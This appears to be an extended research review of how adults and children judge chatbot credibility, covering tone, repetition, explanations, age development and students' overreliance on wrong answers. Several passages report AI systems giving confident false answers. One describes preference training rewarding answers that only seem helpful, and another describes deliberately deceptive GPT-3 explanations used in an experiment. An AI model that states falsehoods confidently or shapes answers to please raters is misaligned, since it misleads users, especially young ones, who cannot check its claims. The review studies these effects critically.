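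The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose phrases matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. People's confidence then followed the models' accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most had no other knowledge to rely on, and across these experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

A more forceful tone is not always more convincing. Wu and colleagues compared hedged answers ("it might be"), plain ones, and assertive ones with words such as "undoubtedly". Hedged answers moved beliefs 10.6 points towards the AI's position, plain answers 15.6 and assertive answers 13.2. Plain answers also made people switch sides more often than hedged ones did, while assertive answers had no such advantage. The researchers tested the plain and assertive tones only against the hedged one, so the gap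 between plain and assertive is less certain. Even so, a designer who removes "undoubtedly" and "clearly" from a chatbot's answers shouldn't expect them to become much less persuasive. The model used the plain tone by default, leaving out hedges unless the researchers asked for them.

Training on human preferences helps explain that default. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same question. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. A rater who can't check a fact has to judge by the answer alone. Imagine ten raters choosing between a false answer, "It opened on 14 May 1887", and "I don't know when it opened". Two look up the date and reject it, but the other eight pick it because it seems more helpful. Training then pushes the chatbot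 towards the false answer, even though no rater wanted one.

The earlier evidence that raters often prefer confident answers to doubtful ones fits this account. If raters also respond to length as participants did in Steyvers and colleagues' study, the same process would reward long explanations. But developers seem to have some control over the outcome, since models from different companies hedged their wrong answers at very different rates in Kelly and colleagues' test.

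A chatbot's confidence is also a weaker sign of accuracy than a person's. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and chatbots both overestimated how well they would do at tasks such as identifying drawings. Afterwards, people who had expected 18 right answers and got 15 typically estimated their score at about 16, while the chatbots did not adjust their estimates. A child who has learned that a classmate sounds less sure after a bad test can't rely on that cue with a chatbot.

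### A supporting explanation

An AI's explanation may persuade because it gives reasons, or because the AI has taken a side. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, separated these two effects. They showed 1,192 American adults 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements, some true and some false. Participants rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and another also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

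A bare false verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a false explanation added another 0.32. False explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than bare verdicts did. With trivia, a bare verdict raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and an explanation added nothing measurable (0.01). Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia, so they don't ask for reasons. An opening date is much more like trivia than like a political headline, so a bare claim about when the footbridge opened may be enough to persuade.

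The trivia result calls for some caution because one item labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation labelled deceptive was the correct one. Other items may have had similar faults.

Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest explanations did. They had not planned this comparison, and it may be a poor measure of the quality of the lies. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move only one point when an honest AI confirms that it is false, but three points when a deceptive AI calls it true.

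Participants believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. An explanation's word count and its score on a standard readability formula did not predict belief in false headlines. These are correlations within a small set of texts, but they are evidence against the idea that length or simple wording persuades by itself. Participants who said they knew more about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline when a false explanation came with it.

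People's own accounts also point to content. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants whose belief in a conspiracy theory fell after talking to a chatbot mostly credited its facts, evidence and logic. Far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. But people don't always know what changed their minds, and it is more flattering to credit good evidence than a confident tone.

### Authority and conversation

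Bare verdicts such as "This is TRUE" are some of the best evidence that authority matters. They give no reasons or detail, and their style can hardly impress anyone, yet they moved beliefs by about a point on a five-point scale. Presumably participants assumed that the AI knew. Those who trusted AI more were also more easily misled by bare verdicts, although this is only a correlation.

Yet readers do not seem to give an AI more authority than other authors. In *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) asked people to find inconsistencies in AI-written explanatory passages. Some readers were told that the author was an AI, some that it was a human, and the rest were told nothing. The groups found about as many errors, told flawed passages from sound ones about equally well, and were equally ready to report a problem. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their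 Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policy shifted people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Labelling the author as an AI or a human did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the message was, even though 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it.

Other experiments have found a bias against AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveys several, including one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know which was which. An "AI-generated" badge may therefore lower trust a little or not at all. Pupils can't use it to identify wrong answers, because it appears on every answer.

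The conversational format may matter more than the brand name. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which 1,222 people received the same information in one of three forms: a chatbot typing out its answer, a voice assistant or a page from an online encyclopedia. Half the topics contained factual errors or contradictions. In both experiments, people who heard the voice assistant were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate information than people who read the encyclopedia page. People who read the chatbot's answers did significantly worse than the encyclopedia readers only in the second experiment. Adding real brand names, such as ChatGPT and Wikipedia, made no difference.

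Ease of understanding can't explain these results. People found the voice assistant more credible than the encyclopedia page even though it was harder to follow, and they found the chatbot and the encyclopedia about equally easy. Both the voice assistant and the chatbot gave them a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being. Anderl and colleagues suggest that people may then assume, as they do in ordinary conversation, that the speaker is trying to tell the truth. However, participants only watched or listened, so the experiments didn't include the back-and-forth of real use.

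Two studies found stronger effects from talking with an AI than from reading its text. In Hedrih's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (2026), 180 adults read an article, then some read an AI summary of it and others discussed it with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot included false details later misremembered the most. A summary with false details did not differ reliably from no summary, though with 36 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with a model changed political views substantially more than reading a 200-word message it had written. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people also got far more material, and the comparison can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of quantity.

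Flores Cruz also tested how fast words appear, which a chatbot's designer can easily change. Readers who saw 100 words a minute caught more inconsistencies than those who saw 600, but they were also more inclined to report problems in general, and were no better at telling flawed passages from sound ones. Slowing down a chatbot's typing might therefore reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Readers with better comprehension and working memory found more errors. Both abilities are still growing at age nine, so a young child may well miss errors that these readers caught.

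### Repetition in other words

A chatbot rarely repeats itself word for word, but the pooled trivia experiments discussed earlier suggest that this makes little difference, since paraphrases raised belief at least as much as exact repeats. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly tested a language model's paraphrases in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They had ChatGPT reword posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about the origins of Covid-19. The 1,200 participants saw identical posts, reworded posts or unrelated ones.

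Neither the reworded posts nor the identical ones significantly raised belief in the false claims overall, and the two did not differ significantly in their effect on belief. Compared with people who saw unrelated posts, those who saw the reworded ones thought that more people agreed with the campaign's broad claim. The identical posts did not have this effect. In an unplanned analysis, the reworded posts also raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans, who were more inclined to believe it beforehand, than among Democrats.

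These results are a poor guide to homework, because most participants had already made up their minds. Their average belief in the exact claims was about 2.5 on a six-point scale, and repetition works best on statements that people can't judge. The girl has no opinion about the footbridge, so the trivia experiments are closer to her case. The finding about agreement is still relevant to her. If the chatbot gives 1887, a search summary gives it in other words, and a classmate has copied it into an essay, she may count three sources when there is only one.

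### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A fluent AI response may also affect whether people answer a question at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI, and the researchers had chosen a model and questions that it almost always got wrong.

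In one experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined only 3% of the time. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered correctly 9% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it, even though they attempted more questions. Some of them must have abandoned an answer they knew or could have guessed. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI averaged 76 out of 100 and people without it averaged 30, which suggests that those with the AI believed its answers and weren't just copying them to finish sooner.

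This experiment tests the effect of having access to AI advice. No group received clumsy or hedged advice, so the result can't show how much fluency contributed. Marcoccia and colleagues say that people might trust the AI, might find it easier to commit to an answer already in front of them, or might not feel the doubt that would normally make them pause. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments also don't show what happens with a chatbot that is usually right. Several newer models answered most of the same questions correctly.

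It helped a little to give participants ten cents for a right answer and take away ten for a wrong one. They consulted the AI less often and were right more often, for example 17% of the time instead of 10%. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI.

Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, and with no money at stake, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%. AI summaries above search results also appear automatically to children.

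## How credibility judgment develops with age

Researchers have run nearly all of the experiments so far on adults. A chatbot's mistakes might mislead a 13-year-old more often than an adult, either because repetition sways young people more or because they are worse at telling true statements from false ones in the first place. If repetition is the problem, a designer's main job would be to keep wrong answers from recurring. If young people instead have poorer truth discernment, meaning a smaller gap between how much they believe true items and how much they believe false ones, they would need help the first time they see an answer.

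### Discernment grows, but repetition works at every age

Lemaire, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection*, tested 432 adolescents aged 11 to 14 and 132 adults whose average age was 27. Participants first rated how interesting they found 28 news headlines, half of them true and half false. After answering questions about their school performance, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 28 new ones from 1 (not accurate at all) to 4 (very accurate). The true headlines came from mainstream news outlets and the false ones from fact-checking websites.

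Discernment rose with age. The 11-year-olds rated true headlines only 0.07 standard deviations above false ones, a gap too small to distinguish from chance, while every older group rated true headlines significantly higher than false ones. Discernment increased clearly between 12 and 13 (by 0.22 standard deviations) and between 14 and adulthood (by 0.40). Lemaire and colleagues say the ability begins at age 12, but they found no significant increase between 11 and 12, so designers shouldn't treat age 12 as a threshold.

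All five age groups rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, and the size of this illusory truth effect did not differ significantly between them (p = .12). The effect may still vary somewhat with age, but with 564 participants a large difference would probably have shown up. Repetition raised perceived accuracy slightly more for false headlines (0.70 standard deviations) than for true ones (0.56).

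Younger teenagers are therefore more exposed to error because they are worse at telling true from false, not because repetition affects them more. But the same effect of repetition can mislead someone with weaker discernment more. Suppose, with invented ratings, that an adult gives new true headlines 2.8 and new false ones 2.0, while an 11-year-old gives them 2.40 and 2.35. If repetition adds 0.2 for both, the adult rates a repeated false headline 2.2, still well below the 2.8 for a new true one, while the child rates it 2.55, above the 2.40 for a new true one.

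Lemaire and colleagues also gave everyone two trick problems. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets, if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right one is 5. Participants who resisted the tempting answers had somewhat better discernment than others of the same age. Scores on these problems statistically accounted for 29% of the link between age and discernment and 70% of the link between age and disbelief in false headlines, but did not account for ratings of true headlines. Learning to stop and think may therefore reduce overreliance more than underreliance. It does not seem to help against repetition, because neither scores on the trick problems nor discernment predicted how much repetition swayed a person.

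Adolescents and adults saw the same headlines, so the adults may have done better partly because they knew more about the world. Lemaire and colleagues argue that the results on the trick problems suggest reasoning mattered too. This only partly answers the objection, because knowledge and reasoning improve over the same years and two problems are too few to measure reasoning well.

The adults' advantage also depends on the claim containing something they can check against what they know. A false headline often contains an oddity that a well-informed reader can notice. The date "14 May 1887" contains none, so an adult who has never heard of the footbridge has no better grounds for rejecting it than a child has. The gap between adults and children is probably smaller for obscure facts than for news.

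### Five-year-olds already respond to repetition

In *The Effect of Repetition on Truth Judgments Across Development*, Fazio and Sherry (2020) tested 24 five-year-olds, 24 ten-year-olds and 32 adults. *How Repetition Affects What Kids and Adults Believe* (2021), an account of the experiment for young readers, describes the procedure. A character called Ruby the Robot read out 24 simple statements about nature, half of them false. Participants did a maze or some puzzles for about a minute, then heard 48 statements, including the original 24, and decided whether each was true. All three groups called repeated statements true more often than new ones. As in the earlier work with adults, repetition had this effect even when participants knew the right answer.

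Five-year-olds treat familiarity as a sign of truth before they develop the ability to reflect on their own thinking in this way, which suggests that the effect does not depend on such reflection. Fazio and Sherry conclude that children learn the link between familiarity and truth early. Groups of 24 are too small to show whether the effect grows stronger or weaker with age, so the evidence that it is stable comes mainly from Lemaire and colleagues' larger sample, whose youngest participants were 11.

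The experimenters told everyone beforehand that some of Ruby's statements would be untrue. The effect appeared anyway, so a general warning doesn't remove it in children. The warning may have weakened the effect, but there was no unwarned group for comparison.

### Confident speakers who have been wrong

Children learn to be wary of a classmate who is always sure of herself, but some of that learning comes later than the rest.

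Preschoolers can already weigh a speaker's past accuracy against how confident she seems. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women talking about animals. Half of the children first heard the women discuss familiar animals. One woman was confident but wrong, saying, for instance, that whales live in the ground, and the other was hesitant but right. The women then disagreed about animals the children did not know, such as a lanternfish. Children who had not heard the first discussion sided with the confident woman 59% of the time, compared with 40% for those who had heard her mistakes. The younger half of this second group chose the two women equally often, while the older half, from about five years and two months, chose the confident one only 32% of the time.

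That woman was wrong every time, which makes her much easier to discount than a chatbot that is always confident and occasionally wrong. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney et al., 2011) offers a better comparison. Adults and children aged five and six heard two witnesses describe an accident. Each witness was right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, while the other was well calibrated, confident when right and hesitant when wrong. Both then made new claims with full confidence. Adults believed the witness who had hesitated when she was wrong, but the children believed the one who had never hesitated.

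Adults who had to do another task at the same time made the same choices as the children. Using calibration to judge credibility apparently takes mental effort, so a teenager who can do it may fail to while doing homework.

Researchers disagree about when children begin to use calibration, or how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy, to judge credibility. The University of British Columbia's *Young children prefer to learn from people who are consistently accurate* describes an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds tracked a person's calibration. Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, found the opposite at age four. In their experiments, a speaker recommended one of two blocks for making a machine play music, and the machine then responded better to the other block. Adults were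 more forgiving if the speaker had admitted to guessing. Four-year-olds' choices fitted a mathematical model based only on whether speakers had been right, and three-year-olds barely tracked accuracy at all.

By eight, the youngest age considered here, most children can probably recognize some misplaced confidence. Gelpí and colleagues review research in which children from about seven judged people who did not overstate their certainty to be nicer, more knowledgeable and better to learn from. Five- and six-year-olds deferred even to someone who confidently stated how many leaves are on all the trees in the world. Older children deferred only when the fact was knowable, such as the number of bones in a rabbit's body. This ability would not help with the footbridge, because someone could know its opening date.

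Children also check more when they have reason to. Orticio and colleagues' *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (2024) reports two experiments with 122 children aged four to seven. Those who had heard false statements gathered more evidence before accepting a claim on a new subject, and the more falsehoods they had heard, the more they checked. Surprise has a similar effect. The Society for Research in Child Development's *Older children more likely to effectively test surprising claims made by adults* cites earlier findings that children over six are more likely than four- and five-year-olds to look for further information after a surprising claim. A mostly accurate chatbot gives children neither reason to check, because they seldom discover its errors and a wrong but plausible date doesn't surprise them.

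### Errors that children notice but do not use

Children may be less critical of text than of speakers. Einav, Levey and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic vigilance online*, cite experiments in which children who had just learned to read accepted printed claims that they rejected when a person said them aloud. To find out whether older, fluent readers are more careful, the researchers gave three pairs of printed web pages to 48 children aged eight to ten. One page in each pair had three obvious mistakes, which were false facts in the North Pole pair (such as polar bears with stripy fur), exaggerations in the seasons pair ("It snows every day during winter") and misspellings in the guitar pair (such as "familee"). The pages in each pair also disagreed about two facts the children did not know, such as which wood guitars are made of, and the children had to choose an answer to each.

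A child who guessed would, on average, take one of the two answers from the accurate page. With spelling mistakes on the other page, the children averaged 1.29, reliably better than guessing. With false facts they averaged 1.10 and with exaggerations 1.02, neither reliably better. Yet when the experimenter asked them to look for the mistakes, they found an average of 7.75 out of nine. Even the 30 children who said they had noticed the page with false facts and correctly picked it out did not reliably avoid its answers. Only 16 of the 48 children ever mentioned accuracy as a reason for a choice. Most explained why an answer seemed plausible to them, and one distrusted a page because "a grown-up can spell but a child can't".

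Each type of error was paired with a different topic, so the experiment can't show precisely how much more spelling matters than facts. But only spelling mistakes made these children wary, and chatbots rarely make them. Chatbots do still state false facts, which did not make the children wary even when they noticed them.

Brown and Gummerum (2025), in *Trust issues*, adapted the task for two groups of English teenagers, 153 aged 11 to 16 and 222 aged 16 to 20. They read two pairs of pages on screen, one about octopus intelligence and the other about antibiotic resistance. In each pair, one page was accurate and the other had four errors, either of spelling or of meaning. Participants then answered four questions on which the pages disagreed, so guessing would give a score of 2. The older group did better than guessing when the errors were of meaning, averaging 2.36 and 2.58 in the two halves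 of the experiment. The younger group did not reliably beat guessing with either kind of error.

Before seeing the web pages, about half of the participants received an accuracy prompt, in which they judged ten real and fake headlines and learned after each one whether they had been right. Similar exercises have made adults less willing to share false news. In this experiment, the prompt had no significant effect on which page participants trusted, in either age group. More than 60% of participants never mentioned accuracy when they explained their choices. Those who did chose the accurate page more often. Brown and Gummerum's figures and discussion are inconsistent about whether the prompt made the older group more or less willing to share the faulty pages, so the experiment doesn't support a conclusion about sharing.

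When Brown and Gummerum asked the younger participants to click on the errors of meaning, about half found none. These teenagers had to scroll through longer pages, whereas Einav and colleagues gave eight-year-olds short printed texts with blatant mistakes, so the results don't show that teenagers are less observant. The older group included undergraduates at the University of Warwick, who may read more critically than other people their age, so a typical 17-year-old may have less of an advantage over a 13-year-old than these scores suggest.

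These results look worse than those of Lemaire and colleagues, whose 13- and 14-year-olds could tell true headlines from false ones to some degree. Judging a headline takes one decision, whereas readers of the web pages had to spot a mistake, conclude that the page was unreliable and then distrust it on another point. Pupils face the same steps when a chatbot makes a mistake about something they know. Nobody in these two experiments used a chatbot, but a designer should not count on one visible error to make a 12-year-old careful about the next answer.

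### Judging who is behind a page

Older teenagers have trouble with real websites too. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, gave 3,446 American high-school students six tasks and let them search the internet freely. The sample matched the country's high-school population. One task asked about a website that claimed to "disseminate factual reports" on climate science, and 96% of students never learned of its ties to the fossil fuel industry. Two-thirds could not tell news stories from advertisements on the home page of the magazine *Slate*.

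In another task, 52% of students accepted an anonymous video as strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States, although it was filmed in Russia. According to the Stanford History Education Group, which ran the study between June 2018 and May 2019, only three of more than 3,000 students found the video's source, even though they could have done so with a quick search. Nine in ten students got no credit on four of the six tasks.

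The students relied on weak signs of credibility, such as a site's appearance, the ending of its web address, its description of itself and the amount of information on it. A chatbot's answer has no web address, but it is tidy and usually full of information. In the experiments described earlier, detail raised adults' confidence, and these students seem to have judged websites in a similar way.

Breakstone and colleagues found that scores varied with students' year in school, grades and family background. They did not test adults, so the survey can't show that teenagers are worse than their parents at judging credibility. The tasks mostly rewarded students for investigating a source, which is a different skill from recognising a false statement. A 16-year-old could be fairly good at rejecting false headlines and still never check who runs a website. Designers who put a link beneath an answer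 will therefore help few users if hardly anyone investigates what it leads to.

### The chatbots that children build

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 learners aged about 8 to 18 built their own chatbots, using sliders to control how the chatbots expressed themselves. At the lowest confidence setting, a chatbot opened answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and at the highest it stated them outright. A transparency slider controlled how openly it explained its reasoning and limits. Each slider ran from 1 to 3 and started at 2.

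| Group | Chatbots | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school (about 8 to 9) | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school (10 to 13) | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school (14 to 18) | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The high-schoolers set the chatbot's confidence significantly lower than both younger groups did, and its transparency significantly higher. No elementary child chose the lowest confidence setting, and no high-schooler chose the lowest transparency setting. Younger children may see a confident tone as a sign that a chatbot is trustworthy, while older ones may want it to admit what it doesn't know.

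A high setting doesn't always mean that, however. Ten of the middle-schoolers' 34 hobby chatbots were designed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil turned confidence right up on such a chatbot so that it would sound sure even when wrong, but set it to medium on a study chatbot so that it would accept correction. Joke chatbots can't explain the whole difference, since middle-schoolers also set higher confidence on their academic chatbots (2.69, against 2.13 for high-schoolers), though the high-schoolers built only a handful of these.

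Some of the middle-schoolers called their wrong-answer chatbots trustworthy because the chatbots did what their makers had built them to do. The youngest children seem to have thought about trust in another way. The researchers did not interview them, but a teacher recalled one who couldn't trust a chatbot based on a character from a class story because the character had eaten everyone's picnic. A child who says she trusts a chatbot may therefore mean that it works properly or is nice, neither of which has much to do with whether its answers are right.

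The high confidence settings conflict with the research in which children from about age seven preferred people who did not overstate their certainty. Children may expect a machine to sound more certain than a person. Or they may see the slider as a style choice, like choosing a voice. Ignorance of the problem is a less likely explanation, at least in middle school, where the lessons covered chatbots' tendency to make things up and pupils reported knowing more about it afterwards.

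The age groups also differed in setting and course format. The elementary children attended a three-week summer programme in person and turned toys into talking characters. The middle-schoolers came to a two-day camp at a university, and the high-schoolers took a six-week course online. Ozturk and colleagues therefore warn that the differences can't be attributed to age alone, and 17 chatbots are very few to represent all high-schoolers. Future studies could test whether a hedge that a 16-year-old takes as honesty makes a nine-year-old think the chatbot is broken.

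### What a designer may assume at each age

The middle column gives findings from young people of about the age listed, with the tested ages in brackets where they differ. The right-hand column is inference, because none of these experiments measured how young people respond to a chatbot's wrong answers.

| Age | Findings | Inferred for chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | Repetition raises belief (tested at 10). Children find obvious false facts when asked to look, but still trust the page that contains them. Spelling mistakes do lower trust. | Clean, confident prose will look reliable. Noticing one error won't make a child doubt the next answer. |
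| 11 to 13 | Discernment is close to nil at 11 and better by 13. Repetition has about the same effect as in adults. Errors on a web page do not reliably lower trust in it (tested at 11 to 16). | A general reminder to think about accuracy will achieve little. Doubt has to be visible on the particular answer. |
| 14 to 18 | Discernment at 14 is still below the adult level. Errors of meaning begin to lower trust (tested at 16 to 20). Few students investigate a source. | Results from adults are a fair guide at 17 and a weaker one at 14. An admission of doubt may raise trust in the chatbot. |

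## What students do with wrong chatbot answers, and whether teaching helps

A few researchers have given students wrong or poor chatbot answers and recorded how the students responded. Their experiments are small, most of the participants were 18 or older, and several of the chatbots are now obsolete. The results are still more relevant to homework than those of experiments with news headlines, because most of the students had a problem to solve and a ready-made answer to it.

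### Eight puzzles, four wrong answers

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools, aged 18 or 19. Each student got eight maths puzzles from a competition for 7th- and 8th-graders, with a screenshot of an answer by ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) below each one. Four answers were right and four were wrong. The researchers picked wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first but contained a mistake that a careful reader could find. In a puzzle about four girls aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, ChatGPT made one of them 6 partway through its solution, yet 21 of the 36 students accepted the answer.

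Overall, the students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 28.5% of the right ones. All but two accepted at least one wrong answer. Students who rejected an answer chose a different one from a list of four. They rejected wrong answers 69 times but chose the correct solution only 22 of those times. A display that makes students doubt an answer is therefore only partly useful if they have no way of finding a better one.

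Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. They seem to have been more reluctant to use ChatGPT in general, rather than better at spotting its mistakes. These are correlations among 36 people, so they are only suggestive.

The experiment differs from homework in several ways. Half of the answers were wrong, far more than a student would get from a good chatbot today. Students couldn't ask ChatGPT to explain a step, and they had little reason to care about their score, since the only reward was a raffle that everyone entered. They were also four or five years older than the competition's usual entrants, so a 13-year-old might do worse on the same puzzles.

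### One question and no follow-up

*The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) reports the only one of these experiments with younger teenagers. During ordinary school hours, 63 French students aged 14 and 15 each worked on six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, either precise or vague. Students could use it or write their own, and could ask as many questions as they liked. They rated every reply, then explained the science in their own words. The researchers separately sorted the replies into good ones, which explained something clearly and in depth, and poor ones, which were vague or circular, or offered an isolated fact.

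The students rated 71.4% of the poor replies as useful, compared with 75.9% of the good ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Only 14 of the 63 students asked any follow-up questions, and they asked 22 in total. Across all 378 problems, students stopped after a single reply at least 94% of the time. On average, they explained about half of their problems correctly.

The 71.4% figure is not a rate of overreliance. Poor replies were shallow, but not necessarily false. The researchers also counted a reply as "useful" if the student gave it the middle rating, meaning general or incomplete, and a student who rated a vague reply that way was describing it quite accurately. The shortage of follow-up questions is harder to discount, although students had little time to ask them, with only an hour for six problems.

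Students also used three-quarters of the suggested questions they had just judged to be poor. A student can apparently notice a weakness and carry on anyway, perhaps because the alternative is more work. Anyone testing an uncertainty display should therefore record what students do with an answer as well as whether they noticed the warning.

The students who were more confident in their knowledge of a topic beforehand were worse at telling good replies from poor ones, as were those with more positive attitudes to AI. The researchers asked students how much they thought they knew but did not test them, so this doesn't show that knowledge is useless.

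### University students, with old and newer models

Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2024), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, gave four problems from a physics olympiad to 39 university students of science and engineering, 27 of whom could use ChatGPT 3.5 and 12 a search engine. The problems needed only school physics, but the researchers had checked that ChatGPT could not solve them directly. Students had 30 minutes and could mark each of ChatGPT's replies as good, neutral or bad. Two physicists later judged about 22% of the replies correct.

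The students gave good marks to 91% of the correct replies and 57% of the wrong ones. The 57% seems to exclude neutral marks, because otherwise it doesn't match the other numbers. If neutral marks are included in the total, the students approved of a little over a third of the wrong replies. They took 62% of their final answers from ChatGPT, and one admitted giving it more of the work as time ran out.

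The students with ChatGPT scored 1.0 out of 12 on average, and those with the search engine scored 1.8. This gap is weak evidence for search engines because both groups did so badly, and because Krupp and colleagues recruited them separately instead of assigning students at random. Most of the search group also took part online. Students in the search group seldom pasted in a whole problem, as the ChatGPT group often did. They mostly looked for formulas and calculations, so they had to do some of the thinking themselves.

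Deutsch and Oca (2026) report very different results in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. At one university, 38 engineering students each judged four solutions, two of them wrong, by GPT-5.1, a much newer model, though no longer the latest. The students accepted a wrong solution only 6 times out of 76 and rejected a right one 16 times out of 76. By these counts, underreliance was the bigger problem, although Deutsch and Oca say the opposite in one passage.

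| Experiment | Participants | Model | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 36 school students, 18 to 19 | GPT-4o | 52% | 28% |
| Abdelghani and colleagues | 63 school students, 14 to 15 | ChatGPT 3.5 | 71% (poor, not always false) | 24% |
| Krupp and colleagues | 27 university students | ChatGPT 3.5 | 57% (without neutral marks) | 9% (without neutral marks) |
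| Deutsch and Oca | 38 university students | GPT-5.1 | 8% | 21% |

The task explains the engineering students' success better than the newer model does, since Deutsch and Oca deliberately picked two of that model's failures. These students had nothing to solve or hand in. They only had to say whether each solution was correct, which encouraged them to look for mistakes, and the questions came from tests of basic concepts in subjects they had studied. Krupp and colleagues' students, by contrast, were struggling with olympiad problems against the clock. An engineering student marking first-year physics is in a teacher's position, unlike a 13-year-old who wants to know an opening date. The 8% is therefore close to a best case, and it is based on only two wrong solutions.

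The engineering students who were more frequent users of AI judged fewer of the four solutions correctly. Frequent use may make people less critical, but weaker students may also turn to AI more often, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

Wrong explanations may harm beginners more than right ones help them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students who were new to diagnosis. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. If the same is true of school pupils, catching errors deserves more weight than it gets in a simple count of good decisions.

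### How students try to catch errors

Many young people already know that chatbots make mistakes. *Inside Middle Schoolers' Take on AI* (Klein, 2025) describes research at Texas Christian University in which middle-schoolers were well aware that AI gets facts wrong. But a pupil can know this and still not know which answers are wrong.

For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), Shoufan and Esmaeil collected written comments from 63 final-year university students of computer engineering on how they spot chatbot errors. In a little over half of the useful comments, students relied on their own judgement, most often because an answer seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Some named long words and needless detail as warning signs, although extra detail made people more confident in the experiments described earlier. The other 46% of comments mentioned some kind of checking.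 The study did not test whether any of these methods worked, and people tend to remember the errors they caught.

Students need to know a subject to judge a chatbot's answers about it directly. An opinion essay in Education Week (2024) quotes the computer scientist Hal Abelson's advice to students to be suspicious when something "sounds fishy", and objects that students are at school because they don't yet know enough to tell. In the essay's example, a chatbot reported that an unknown British soldier fired first at the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution, and that two or three British soldiers died. Neither claim sounds odd, but nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier died there.

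Checking can fail too. About 30% of the comments on checking described going back to the same model, for instance to see whether its answer changed. This can expose random guessing, but not an error the model repeats. Before their survey, Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 basic mechanics questions, 100 times each. It never got three of them right, and on two of those three it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so asking again would have reassured a student that the wrong answer was right.

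### A short text about ChatGPT's limits

The simplest remedy is to tell students about the problem. Before the puzzles, Puppart and Aru randomly chose 19 of their 36 students to read a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts words, what mistakes it makes and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real errors. These students spent about four minutes on it. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

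Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a real benefit. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, and a 27-point drop would be well worth four minutes of a student's time.

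The clearer effect was that students who read the longer text rejected more of the right answers, 36.8% compared with 19.1% in the comparison group. This difference was significant, but it comes from the same small sample and needs repeating. The readers became more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the gap in the comparison group was 25 points.

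The text would do more harm if the chatbot were more accurate, because students would have more right answers to reject by mistake. If the same rates held for 100 answers, 90 of them right, students without the text would make about 77 good decisions and students with it about 62. The rates would probably change as students noticed that the chatbot was usually right, so these numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect.

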